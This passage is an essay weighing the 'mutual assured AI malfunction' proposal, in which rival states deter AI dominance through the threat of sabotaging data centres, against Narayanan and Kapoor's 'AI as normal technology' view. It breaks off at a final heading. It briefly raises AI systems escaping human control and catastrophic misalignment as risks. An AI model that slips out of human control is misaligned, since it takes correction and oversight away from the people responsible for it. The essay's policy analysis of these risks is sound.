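# The "AI as normal technology" objection to mutual assured AI malfunction

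## What do the two sides propose, and where do they disagree?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that are developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The expectation that rivals would sabotage its AI project should deter any state from trying to use AI to dominate them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

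A month later, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) offered a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as gradually, with people in control throughout. They think drastic policies designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. The objection to MAIM that follows is that threats of sabotage are dangerous, while the danger that justifies them may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor have never put it that way, however, and it matters which parts of the objection are theirs.

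### The three-part strategy

Hendrycks and his co-authors define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They worry about states racing one another to build it, about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and about AI systems slipping out of human control. Their strategy has three parts:

- Deterrence, in the form of MAIM, restrains the great powers.
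- Nonproliferation limits who can obtain powerful AI, through control of chips, of models' trained parameters and of access to the finished systems. Its targets are "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.
- Competitiveness keeps a state strong in the meantime. Here they recommend making AI chips at home (the West depends on Taiwan for them), securing a supply of drones, writing law for AI agents and preparing for mass automation.

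*Superintelligence Strategy* arrives at mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) by rejecting three alternatives. The paper argues that leaving developers alone would give anyone access to weaponisable AI. It argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and because nobody could verify compliance. It gives most attention to a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended in 2024. It argues that China would see the site by satellite and would not wait for the result. MAIM largely extends this last argument to any state's bid for AI dominance.

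Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on comparing AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology because, like AI, these add to a nation's power and can cause mass destruction. They adapt most of their proposed policies from those used for these technologies. For example, they want governments to track AI chips as they track enriched uranium. They grant that other writers' comparisons to electricity, ordinary software and the printing press are useful starting points, but say they all "fail to emphasize the grave national security implications of AI".

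Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as a guide to how fast a technology spreads through an economy. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the comparison because it leaves out weapons. They do not argue there that it gets the speed wrong, although elsewhere they expect automation to move faster than the Industrial Revolution did.

### How MAIM works

Suppose a government learns that a rival is close to superintelligence. The rival could use the system to gain a strategic monopoly, meaning complete dominance over every other state, including nuclear powers. It could also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Either outcome threatens the government's survival, so it can't safely wait. Both dangers grow if the rival attempts an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AIs designs the next generation.

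A government in that position will want to disable the project, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it can. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide and even harder to defend. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies, hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Every government can work this out, so a state that races for dominance should expect to lose its project before completion, which makes the attempt not worthwhile. This holds without a treaty, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the "default regime" and say that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

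Their ladder of escalation has five rungs:

1. espionage against a rival's AI developers;
2. covert sabotage;
3. overt cyberattacks;
4. physical strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them;
5. wider hostilities, including threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

They expect that physical strikes will probably be unnecessary.

A state that expects rivals to sabotage its bid may still have reason to make it. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues pointed out that a state which halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival has destroyed, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that deterrence can be useful without being absolute. If rivals tie their threats to the riskiest methods, especially an intelligence recursion, a racing state has a reason to choose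 safer ones. It must also spend heavily on protection, which slows it down, and if it fortifies itself and refuses all talks, it reveals its intentions. The reply is sensible, but it makes a weaker claim for MAIM than the original one, which was that a state can simply expect to lose its project.

A standoff like this could go wrong through haste or misunderstanding, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures to steady it:

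- Governments should make the rungs of the ladder common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war.
- They should improve their ability to disable projects by cyberattack, so as not to need missiles.
- They should build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos.
- They should keep big stocks of AI chips away from rogue regimes, because deterrence presupposes rational opponents.
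- They should agree not to fortify their AI projects. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which preserved each superpower's vulnerability to the other.
- They should accept inspection, so that a rival can tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that runs a consumer chatbot. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only a verdict, which would protect each side's secrets.

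*Superintelligence Strategy* expresses the hope that the standoff will not last for decades but will give states time to reach détente. They could then jointly supervise a slow and very cautious intelligence recursion and share the benefits.

They also deny advocating attacks on anyone's AI facilities, and compare themselves to the Cold War analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wishing for a nuclear war. That defence fits the ladder better than the list of measures, where they recommend expanding a country's means of cyberattack. Someone who believes that AI is a normal technology can reject this advice but still has to ask whether governments will behave as predicted.

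### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a close parallel to mutual assured destruction, with paired diagrams of stable and unstable outcomes. Six months later Hendrycks and Khoja called the parallel "pedagogical" and stressed the differences. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of devastating retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on pre-emption, with rivals acting before the event they fear. The closest analogy is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that a state therefore need not be able to strike back after an attack, as it must under nuclear deterrence. It also matters little whether the victim can identify the saboteur, because the prospect of losing the project deters in any case. Nuclear deterrence has helped to prevent nuclear war for most of a century, but MAIM need only hold for some years, until states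 have something more verifiable.

Pre-emption has a drawback that Hendrycks and Khoja say little about. A government that pre-empts acts on its own forecast of what a rival's project will become, whereas one that retaliates responds to an attack that has already happened. MAIM therefore depends much more on whether AI can deliver dominance than nuclear retaliation depends on any comparable forecast.

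### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "AI as normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool. They predict that AI's large effects will take decades to arrive and that people and institutions will stay in charge of it. They recommend that governments treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. In their companion to the essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean minor or predictable. They expect surprises, and cite the spread of AI companions as one that most observers did not foresee.

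The prediction depends on distinguishing stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people and firms adopt the products, and their use becomes general through the slow social process of diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only once owners had redesigned whole factories around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

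Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they reject the assumption that capability turns into power by itself. They argue that people decide what a system may do and can limit it in many ways, including audits, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes. Because these limits may not prevent every catastrophe, they also recommend that societies build resilience beforehand, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

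The two sides disagree about when to intervene. Under MAIM, rivals stop a project during development, because by the time anyone uses a superintelligence it may be too late. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that both benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and that deployment offers many opportunities to intervene. They present this as a worldview, without defending it point by point, and describe what they consider the median outcome without attaching probabilities to it.

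### Which premises are in dispute

MAIM needs four things to be true, and the essay bears on them unequally.

| Premise of MAIM | Position of Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is reachable | They dispute it |
| Sole possession of it would be decisive | They dispute it for civilian uses and leave military AI aside |
| Rival governments will see it that way | They do not take up the question |
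| Rivals can observe and disable a project | They do not discuss sabotage, but doubt that governments can keep monitoring data centres |

The two sides disagree about whether superintelligence is reachable partly because they compare AI with different things. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with unaided humans, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with humans who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent. In the companion guide they call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". Their claim could hold even if a machine outdid every unaided human, and so came close to the definition in *Superintelligence Strategy*, provided that everyone had something similar to work with. But MAIM concerns the case in which one state has such a machine and its rivals have only much weaker AI, so what people can do with AI's help would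 give those rivals little reassurance.

The two sides are further apart on decisive power. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state would gain its monopoly mainly through weapons, or through defences that cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they "explicitly exclude military AI" from their analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own. For accidents in civilian uses of AI, they argue that nuclear power is a better analogy than nuclear weapons, because countries raced to build bombs but not power stations. They again leave military AI out of this comparison, though they call it a real concern. Both sides could be right, since Narayanan and Kapoor reject the weapons analogy for civilian AI, while Hendrycks and colleagues adopt it for national security.

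Governments could fear superintelligence even if it were out of reach. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call the talk of a U.S.-China arms race "shrill" and observe that it concerns the development of models, with no matching rush to adopt AI carelessly. They do not consider what a government that believed such talk might do.

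In arguing against nonproliferation, Narayanan and Kapoor say that surveillance of data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) adds that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Neither point was aimed at MAIM, but both would count against it, because rivals have to find a project before they can sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have anticipated this difficulty, since they suggest that inspections by AI could help in a far future when development needs fewer chips and less centralisation.

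### Who has answered whom

The two sides have barely addressed each other in print. Narayanan and Kapoor never mention MAIM in their essay, and they cite *Superintelligence Strategy* only once, without comment, in a note to the section on nonproliferation. In the companion guide, they mention that Schmidt and Selina Xu discussed their essay in depth in a *New York Times* opinion piece, but they do not discuss Schmidt's deterrence proposal. In a May 2026 essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, they argue against nonproliferation again, at length, but still do not mention MAIM.

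Hendrycks and Khoja, in turn, do not name Narayanan or Kapoor in their defence of MAIM, which appeared on 22 September 2025. They answer Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, David Abecassis, Jason Ross Arnold, and Rehman and his colleagues. By their account, these critics mostly question whether the threats would work, asking whether a rival could see a breakthrough coming, whether an intelligence recursion would leave time to respond, and whether states can agree on the thresholds that would provoke sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney come closest to the normal-technology view when they doubt that one state could pull decisively ahead, given that the United States and China seem to be only months apart. But they are questioning how large a lead could be, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor question how much any lead in AI is worth.

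The two sides explicitly disagree about nonproliferation. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to guard AI chips like fissile material and to ban the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, once the models match an expert virologist's skill. Narayanan and Kapoor consider nonproliferation unenforceable and brittle, and tell policymakers to reject it.

The objection to deterrence is an inference from Narayanan and Kapoor's premises. The argument would be roughly that if AI yields power only as people slowly put it to use, a rival's lead in building models is not an emergency. A government would then have no good reason to sabotage the rival's project, and threatening to do so would risk a war over a danger that ordinary policy could handle. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a good deal of support for the idea that AI's effects on an economy arrive slowly. They offer much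 less for the conclusion that a rival's lead is not an emergency, because a government would most fear the rival's weapons, which their analysis does not cover.

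## Would superintelligence give one state decisive power?

Apart from the danger that a state loses control of its AI, rivals have reason to sabotage a project to build superintelligence only if the state behind the project could use it to overpower them. Hendrycks and colleagues think it could, and describe two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but they would keep their nuclear deterrent. A state with a strategic monopoly could also neutralize that deterrent, and would then decide what happened to everyone else.

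### The argument for decisive power

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state might gain subnuclear dominance through a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or advanced drones. A strategic monopoly would take more. The possibilities they mention are sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and expose nuclear submarines, AI that finds every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that stops an enemy from striking back. They do not estimate how likely any of these technologies is or how long it would take to build.

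The speed of invention matters more to them than any one weapon. A state with sole possession of superintelligence would have superhuman scientists and engineers, and could field new weapons faster than its rivals could answer the old ones. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a state to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. (The Spaniards also had smallpox and many thousands of local allies on their side, so the comparison gives technology too much credit.)

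The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so the argument also needs a way for a short lead to become decisive. The proposed mechanism is intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, which would give it the equivalent of a million researchers. They do not assume that progress would speed up in proportion, but they point out that even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

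Suppose two states are six months apart, and progress becomes ten times faster once a state starts a recursion. By the time the follower starts its own, the leader has made as much progress as five years would have brought at the old pace. If the follower then speeds up just as much, it stays six months behind, which is still five years of progress at the old pace. The leader would have to do something decisive within those six months or hold the follower back.

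In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes how superintelligence might give one state decisive power. The leading state could use its AI to interfere with rival AI projects while it builds up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. A trailing state might close the gap by stealing the leading state's models, though it could not make as much use of them if it had fewer chips.

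The argument as a whole has four steps, and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay bears on three of them.

| Step | Their objection |
|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research, and progress speeds up sharply | Automation of research will probably grow gradually |
| The resulting AI far outdoes people who have weaker AI | Power comes from technology, which people also use, and in many tasks people are already near the limit |
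| The leading state turns its AI into weapons before rivals catch up | Invention, products, adoption and diffusion each have speed limits, and national power depends on diffusion |
| The weapons defeat the rivals' forces, including nuclear ones | None, since they leave military AI aside |

### Automating AI research

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might one day improve its own methods without limit, but they think it more likely that automation will gradually take over AI research, as it has been doing already. They also doubt that more research means proportionally more progress. AI researchers have often concentrated on popular ideas, and they sidelined neural networks for decades. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. A million artificial researchers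 could make that problem worse.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, argues that the model behind the project's *AI 2027* scenario contains no sudden jump either. An exponential curve is continuous and can still be very steep. The paper compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it, but which nobody would want to ski down. The paper is right that gradual change can be fast. A tenfold speedup could arrive gradually over a couple of years and still leave a rival far behind.

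Hendrycks and Khoja add that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. They quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote that AI could turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has discussed doing a decade of research in a year or even a month. Both men run companies that sell AI, and their plans are not evidence that a recursion would work. Hendrycks and Khoja also note that, in most projections, a recursion takes months to years to reach superintelligence. Delaney points out that if a recursion took too long, the leader might never get far enough ahead.

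METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Research will not necessarily speed up as much, because a model that can finish a long programming job may still be poor at choosing which experiments to run. AI would need to do both to build successively better AI without human help.

### Outdoing people who have AI too

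Narayanan and Kapoor think that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that talk of intelligence obscures this. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another tool that adds to the power of the people who use it.

This is a reasonable argument against the fear that a clever machine will overpower its makers, but a much weaker one against the fear that one state will overpower another. If technology makes people powerful, a state with far better technology can dominate people who are just as clever. Hendrycks and colleagues use the Conquistadors to make this point. Delaney makes the related point that supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities rather than on any particular threshold of superintelligence, so the question is how large that gap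 can get.

The advantage from superintelligence would stay small if people were already close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be true of many important tasks, because chance causes errors that no amount of skill can remove. They make two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The AI Futures Project accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason for them to be at the human level, because new methods and exceptional people have often beaten the previous best.

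On forecasting, the latest comparison with experts comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, who reports on a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. The scores since 2024 show how quickly the bots caught up:

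| Round | Bots' average score against the professionals (0 = equal) | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the spring round, Metaculus compared the two teams on 99 questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The questions covered business, health, sport and other topics as well as geopolitics and elections, so the tournament is a somewhat loose test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The bots matched the professionals but did not outperform them. On this evidence the prediction has held, though it looks much less likely to keep holding than it did in 2025.

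The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) also compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and one ranked above their median forecast on questions from prediction markets. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects to measuring improving AI against a fixed human baseline. The institute itself acknowledges this weakness. Another reason for caution is that, on the market questions, none of the benchmark's 527 entrants, human or AI, had demonstrably beaten the market price supplied with the question (Dominus, 2026).

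Military planners mostly want to know how an enemy would respond to their own actions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that conditional forecasts of this kind remain an open challenge. Parity in forecasting is also weak evidence about weapons design. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example for Narayanan and Kapoor, because people are more plausibly near the maximum possible performance there than in energy generation. Engineers trying to track submarines face physical obstacles, and may have much more room for improvement than people predicting elections.

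The evidence on persuasion is less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). In a separate study, AI competed with professional canvassers to obtain real donations to charity.

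Donating to charity isn't an act against self-interest in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor intended, even though it costs the giver money. They had already discussed an experiment in which an AI persuaded people to forfeit a £20 bonus to charity, and considered it weak evidence because people often give to charity voluntarily. By that standard their prediction remains untested, but their reason for making it is now weaker. If experienced canvassers had been near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, AI could hardly have shifted attitudes by so much more than they did, even allowing that typing may not suit people who normally persuade by talking. Persuading someone to give to charity is also very different from what would matter to a military, such as talking an officer into disobeying orders or a government into disarming.

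### From a lead in AI to weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case that better AI takes a long time to change the world. Productivity gains from electrification took almost 40 years to appear, and they see similar limits on AI. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so AI has to learn it on the job, often separately in each organisation.

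The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis, when the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures don't measure how much each person uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to the same problem in an August 2024 survey, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

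The AI Futures Project has a better argument, which is that its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. The companies are lightly regulated and know their own product well, so slow diffusion would hardly delay a recursion. The evidence about armed forces is thinner. The AI Futures Project cites $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies, but admits that it does not know the details of military use. The contracts show that the Pentagon wants AI, but not how quickly it can change the way it fights. The AI Futures Project also grants that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where it requires robots and refitted factories. It expects AI to help overcome these barriers, but they could still slow a military build-up, because most weapons are made in factories.

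In their 2026 reply to Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves remark that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. They were writing about criminals and terrorists, but the same might be true of a military in some cases. A small cyber unit could use a new hacking system almost at once, against networks that already exist. Drones, submarine sensors and missile interceptors would take longer, because a state has to manufacture them in quantity and train soldiers to use them. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to agree, since they class the design of military drones as a "tame" technical problem, but count securing supply chains and adapting military organisations to AI among the "wicked" ones, which are open-ended and resist purely technical fixes. If the leading state has only six months before its rival starts a recursion too, the cyberweapon is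 the most plausible item on their list.

A state could also outgrow its rivals economically, which is the slower route Delaney describes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to turn capital into labour, making a country's economic power depend on how many advanced chips it has. Narayanan and Kapoor can appeal here to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who showed that countries differ greatly in how well they spread innovations through their economies, and that this has a major effect on their overall power. On Ding's account, the country that invents the best AI may gain less from it than a country that uses slightly worse AI everywhere. This is a strong objection to the idea that a lead in models brings economic dominance by itself, but it has little force against a weapon that works as soon as a small unit deploys it.

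### The nuclear deterrent

Even a state with much better weapons would have to neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces before it had a strategic monopoly. Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could do so. Governments can isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks, which protects them from cyberattack. More speculative schemes, such as using tiny drones to block missile launchers with small explosions, would probably miss some targets and leave dozens of warheads for retaliation.

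To show that attackers often have the advantage, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American attempt to build a shield against Soviet missiles, which failed despite heavy investment. That failure is a further reason to doubt their own suggestion that AI might produce a missile defence good enough to cancel a rival's deterrent. They can answer that superintelligence would be far better at engineering than the people who tried in the 1980s, but that argument relies on abilities nobody can yet assess.

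Reliability is an even greater difficulty. A disarming strike must succeed almost everywhere on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse it against the actual forces it targets. A criminal hacker, by contrast, can fail against a hundred targets and still profit from the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI products often perform well in tests long before people can depend on them. They had civilian products in mind, but a general staking a country's survival on an untried system would have more reason than any company to worry about that gap.

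Subnuclear dominance is more plausible, because it requires neither perfection nor a complete change in how a military works. A state that could shut down a rival's power grid and ports at will would have an enormous advantage until the rival threatened to use its nuclear weapons.

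## Does deterrence by sabotage make sense if nobody knows who is right?

Nobody can yet say whether AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent, but MAIM may not depend on the answer, because governments act on what they believe. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its AI project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". Hendrycks and Khoja add that states cannot stake their security on the hope that the leading AI companies are wrong about automated research. This is the strongest reply MAIM's defenders have to the normal-technology view. If leaders in Beijing or Moscow take the possibility of superintelligence seriously enough, they may behave as MAIM predicts without being sure of it, even if Narayanan and Kapoor turn out to be right about the technology.

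This is also a reason to worry about MAIM. If AI is normal, a government that acted on the same belief would wreck data centres that ran useful services, and risk a war, to stop a superweapon that was never coming. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar case in their diagram of how an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence might end. On one path, the United States pulls ahead of China and keeps control of an intelligence recursion, but gets no superweapon. Global power barely shifts, yet China still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. They intend the diagram as a warning against racing, but this path also shows how states could reach a crisis over superintelligence that none of them has.

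Fear of a rival's project may not be enough to make a government attack it. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals people across most tasks, could tempt states into war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a report from the research organisation RAND, which suggests that leaders might strike if they believed both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that force could prevent this without starting a general war. Whatever one thinks of AGI, it is hard to be confident that a war with a nuclear-armed rival would stay small. Nobody doubted that nuclear weapons worked, yet neither of the preventive attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues recall took place: Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on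 the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

### Prediction and advice

MAIM is partly a prediction that states will sabotage threatening projects and partly advice on how they should prepare to do so. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't make clear which it offers. A commenter who defended the paper beneath their article agreed that this "could have been clearer". *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by MAIM's authors, has the same ambiguity. It predicts that MAIM will become the default regime, then describes what the United States must make clear to its rivals for it to work.

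Delaney later separated the two and put numbers on the prediction:

- a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it;
- if so, a 60% chance that China will sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months;
- if China does that, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. None of them requires superintelligence to actually confer dominance, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the technology without the estimate changing much. Their view affects the prediction only if it changes what governments believe. That might happen over time, since Delaney expects China to watch American AI closely, and a government doing so should eventually notice if nothing dramatic happens.

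The objection applies much more directly to the advice. Building up the means of sabotage costs a state money and makes its rivals nervous, which is worthwhile only if the danger is real. The advice can also help create the fear it responds to. Delaney lists raising China's concern about an American race for superintelligence as a possible policy for readers who prefer MAIM to such a race. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attacks on AI projects to become more acceptable as security experts grasp what superintelligence would mean. If AI is a normal technology, persuading a nuclear power that its survival is at stake would be a serious mistake.

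Some of the advice still applies, however. A planner who thinks the fear is unfounded can expect other governments to feel it, and so has a reason to want a clear escalation ladder.

### How sure would a government have to be?

A simple calculation shows what the two sides are really disagreeing about. The numbers here are invented and serve only as an illustration. Let p be the chance that a rival's project would prove decisive, e the chance that sabotage would stop it, L the loss that stopping it would avert, and C the cost of the escalation that sabotage brings. Sabotage pays if

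p × e × L > C.

Set L at 100. The table gives the value of p above which a government should attack.

| | Low cost of escalation (C = 5) | High cost of escalation (C = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage works half the time (e = 0.5) | 10% | 40% |
| Sabotage works a quarter of the time (e = 0.25) | 20% | 80% |

Suppose a government is 85% confident that AI is normal and that the rival's project is therefore no threat, so p is 15%. If sabotage has small downsides and works half the time, the government should attack anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore have to show that AI is very probably normal, not just probably normal, or that sabotage has large downsides or is unreliable. But a government that attacked at this level of confidence would be attacking a harmless project 85% of the time.

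Hendrycks and colleagues say that some of the cyberattacks they want states to develop would cause "minimal diplomatic fallout". That would lower C, making each attack less dangerous, but a government would also need less evidence before attacking, so there could be many more attacks on projects that threatened nobody.

If the possible loss is large enough, the evidence hardly affects the decision. A government that sets L at 10,000 because it fears human extinction should attack whenever p exceeds 0.4%, even if escalation would do great harm.

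### The case against such sums

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of deciding. They say a probability must be based on either a record of similar events or a precise model. Insurers have records of car accidents, and poker players can work out the odds from the rules, but nobody has anything comparable for AI risk. Forecasters rely on personal judgment instead, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. In the illustration, two analysts who put p at 4% and 40% would give opposite advice at the low value for the harm from escalation, and nobody could establish which was right.

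"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that it can be unclear whether a policy will help or harm, as well as by how much. Its example is nonproliferation, which it says might make catastrophes more likely. Sabotage, similarly, might stop a reckless project or might persuade the rival to start again underground with less regard for safety. People also differ over how bad an outcome would be. Anyone who counts all the future lives that extinction would prevent can make the estimated loss, L, as large as they like.

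Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish risks that might turn out to be zero from risks that are certainly real. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the question. Nuclear war is a risk of the second kind, because no amount of measurement could show that the risk was never there. They call risks like the asteroid's "speculative" and include catastrophic misalignment among them. They don't apply the term to one state's dominance over another, but it seems to fit. Under MAIM, states would then accept a greater risk of nuclear war, which everyone knows is real, to reduce a risk that may not exist.

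I find this more persuasive than the complaint about probabilities, but a government may not have time to wait for better measurements. Astronomers could wait because 2032 was years away, whereas a government that expects a recursion to take months may not get better measurements in time. A government that refuses to estimate p still has to decide whether to act, and if it holds back, it is behaving as if p were below the threshold.

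Instead of such calculations, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove false. They also want policies that people with very different values can accept, and they object to restrictions on freedom that rest on beliefs reasonable people can reject. They were writing about governments and their own citizens. States have no common authority whose legitimacy is at stake, but the practical point still applies. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept the other's view of which data centres it may operate.

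### Which parts of MAIM would pass?

Applied to MAIM's components, the test of doing no harm gives roughly these results:

| Measure | If AI is normal | If a rival is close to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | Some loss of secrecy, but fewer false alarms | Early warning |
| Talks about what would provoke sabotage | Little harm, unless they spread alarm | Less chance of an accidental war |
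| Data centres far from cities | Higher building costs | Fewer deaths in an attack |
| Agreement not to fortify data centres | Useful infrastructure stays exposed to every enemy | Rivals can still stop the project |
| A larger stock of cyberattacks | Rivals build the same, and someone may use them | An alternative to missiles |
| Sabotage itself | Damage and a risk of war for nothing | Possibly prevents domination |

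Inspection is the policy that holds up best when nobody knows who is right. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one supports MAIM, because it would give governments the option of enforcing a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor call transparency "unconditionally helpful", but they mainly mean that companies should disclose more to regulators and the public, which is much easier than letting in a rival state's inspectors.

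Governments may not be able to secure inspections without threats of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the prospect of an attack gives states the leverage to demand inspection, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will rush to set up verification without a strong cause. Mazarr, who works at RAND, proposes trying to do without the threats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and the United States would back its promise with greater transparency. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, and would also disperse and harden data centres so that nobody could gain by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience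 rather than threats. Both proposals contradict MAIM's advice to leave data centres vulnerable.

Strictly speaking, renouncing sabotage doesn't pass the test either. If a rival reached superintelligence and used it to dominate everyone else, the states that had held back would have done themselves great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar risk in their own proposals. They favour some measures that could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as releasing open models, but advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. Applying their standard therefore still requires judging how likely superintelligence is, though the standard counts heavily against acts that can't be undone.

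### Critics who take superintelligence seriously

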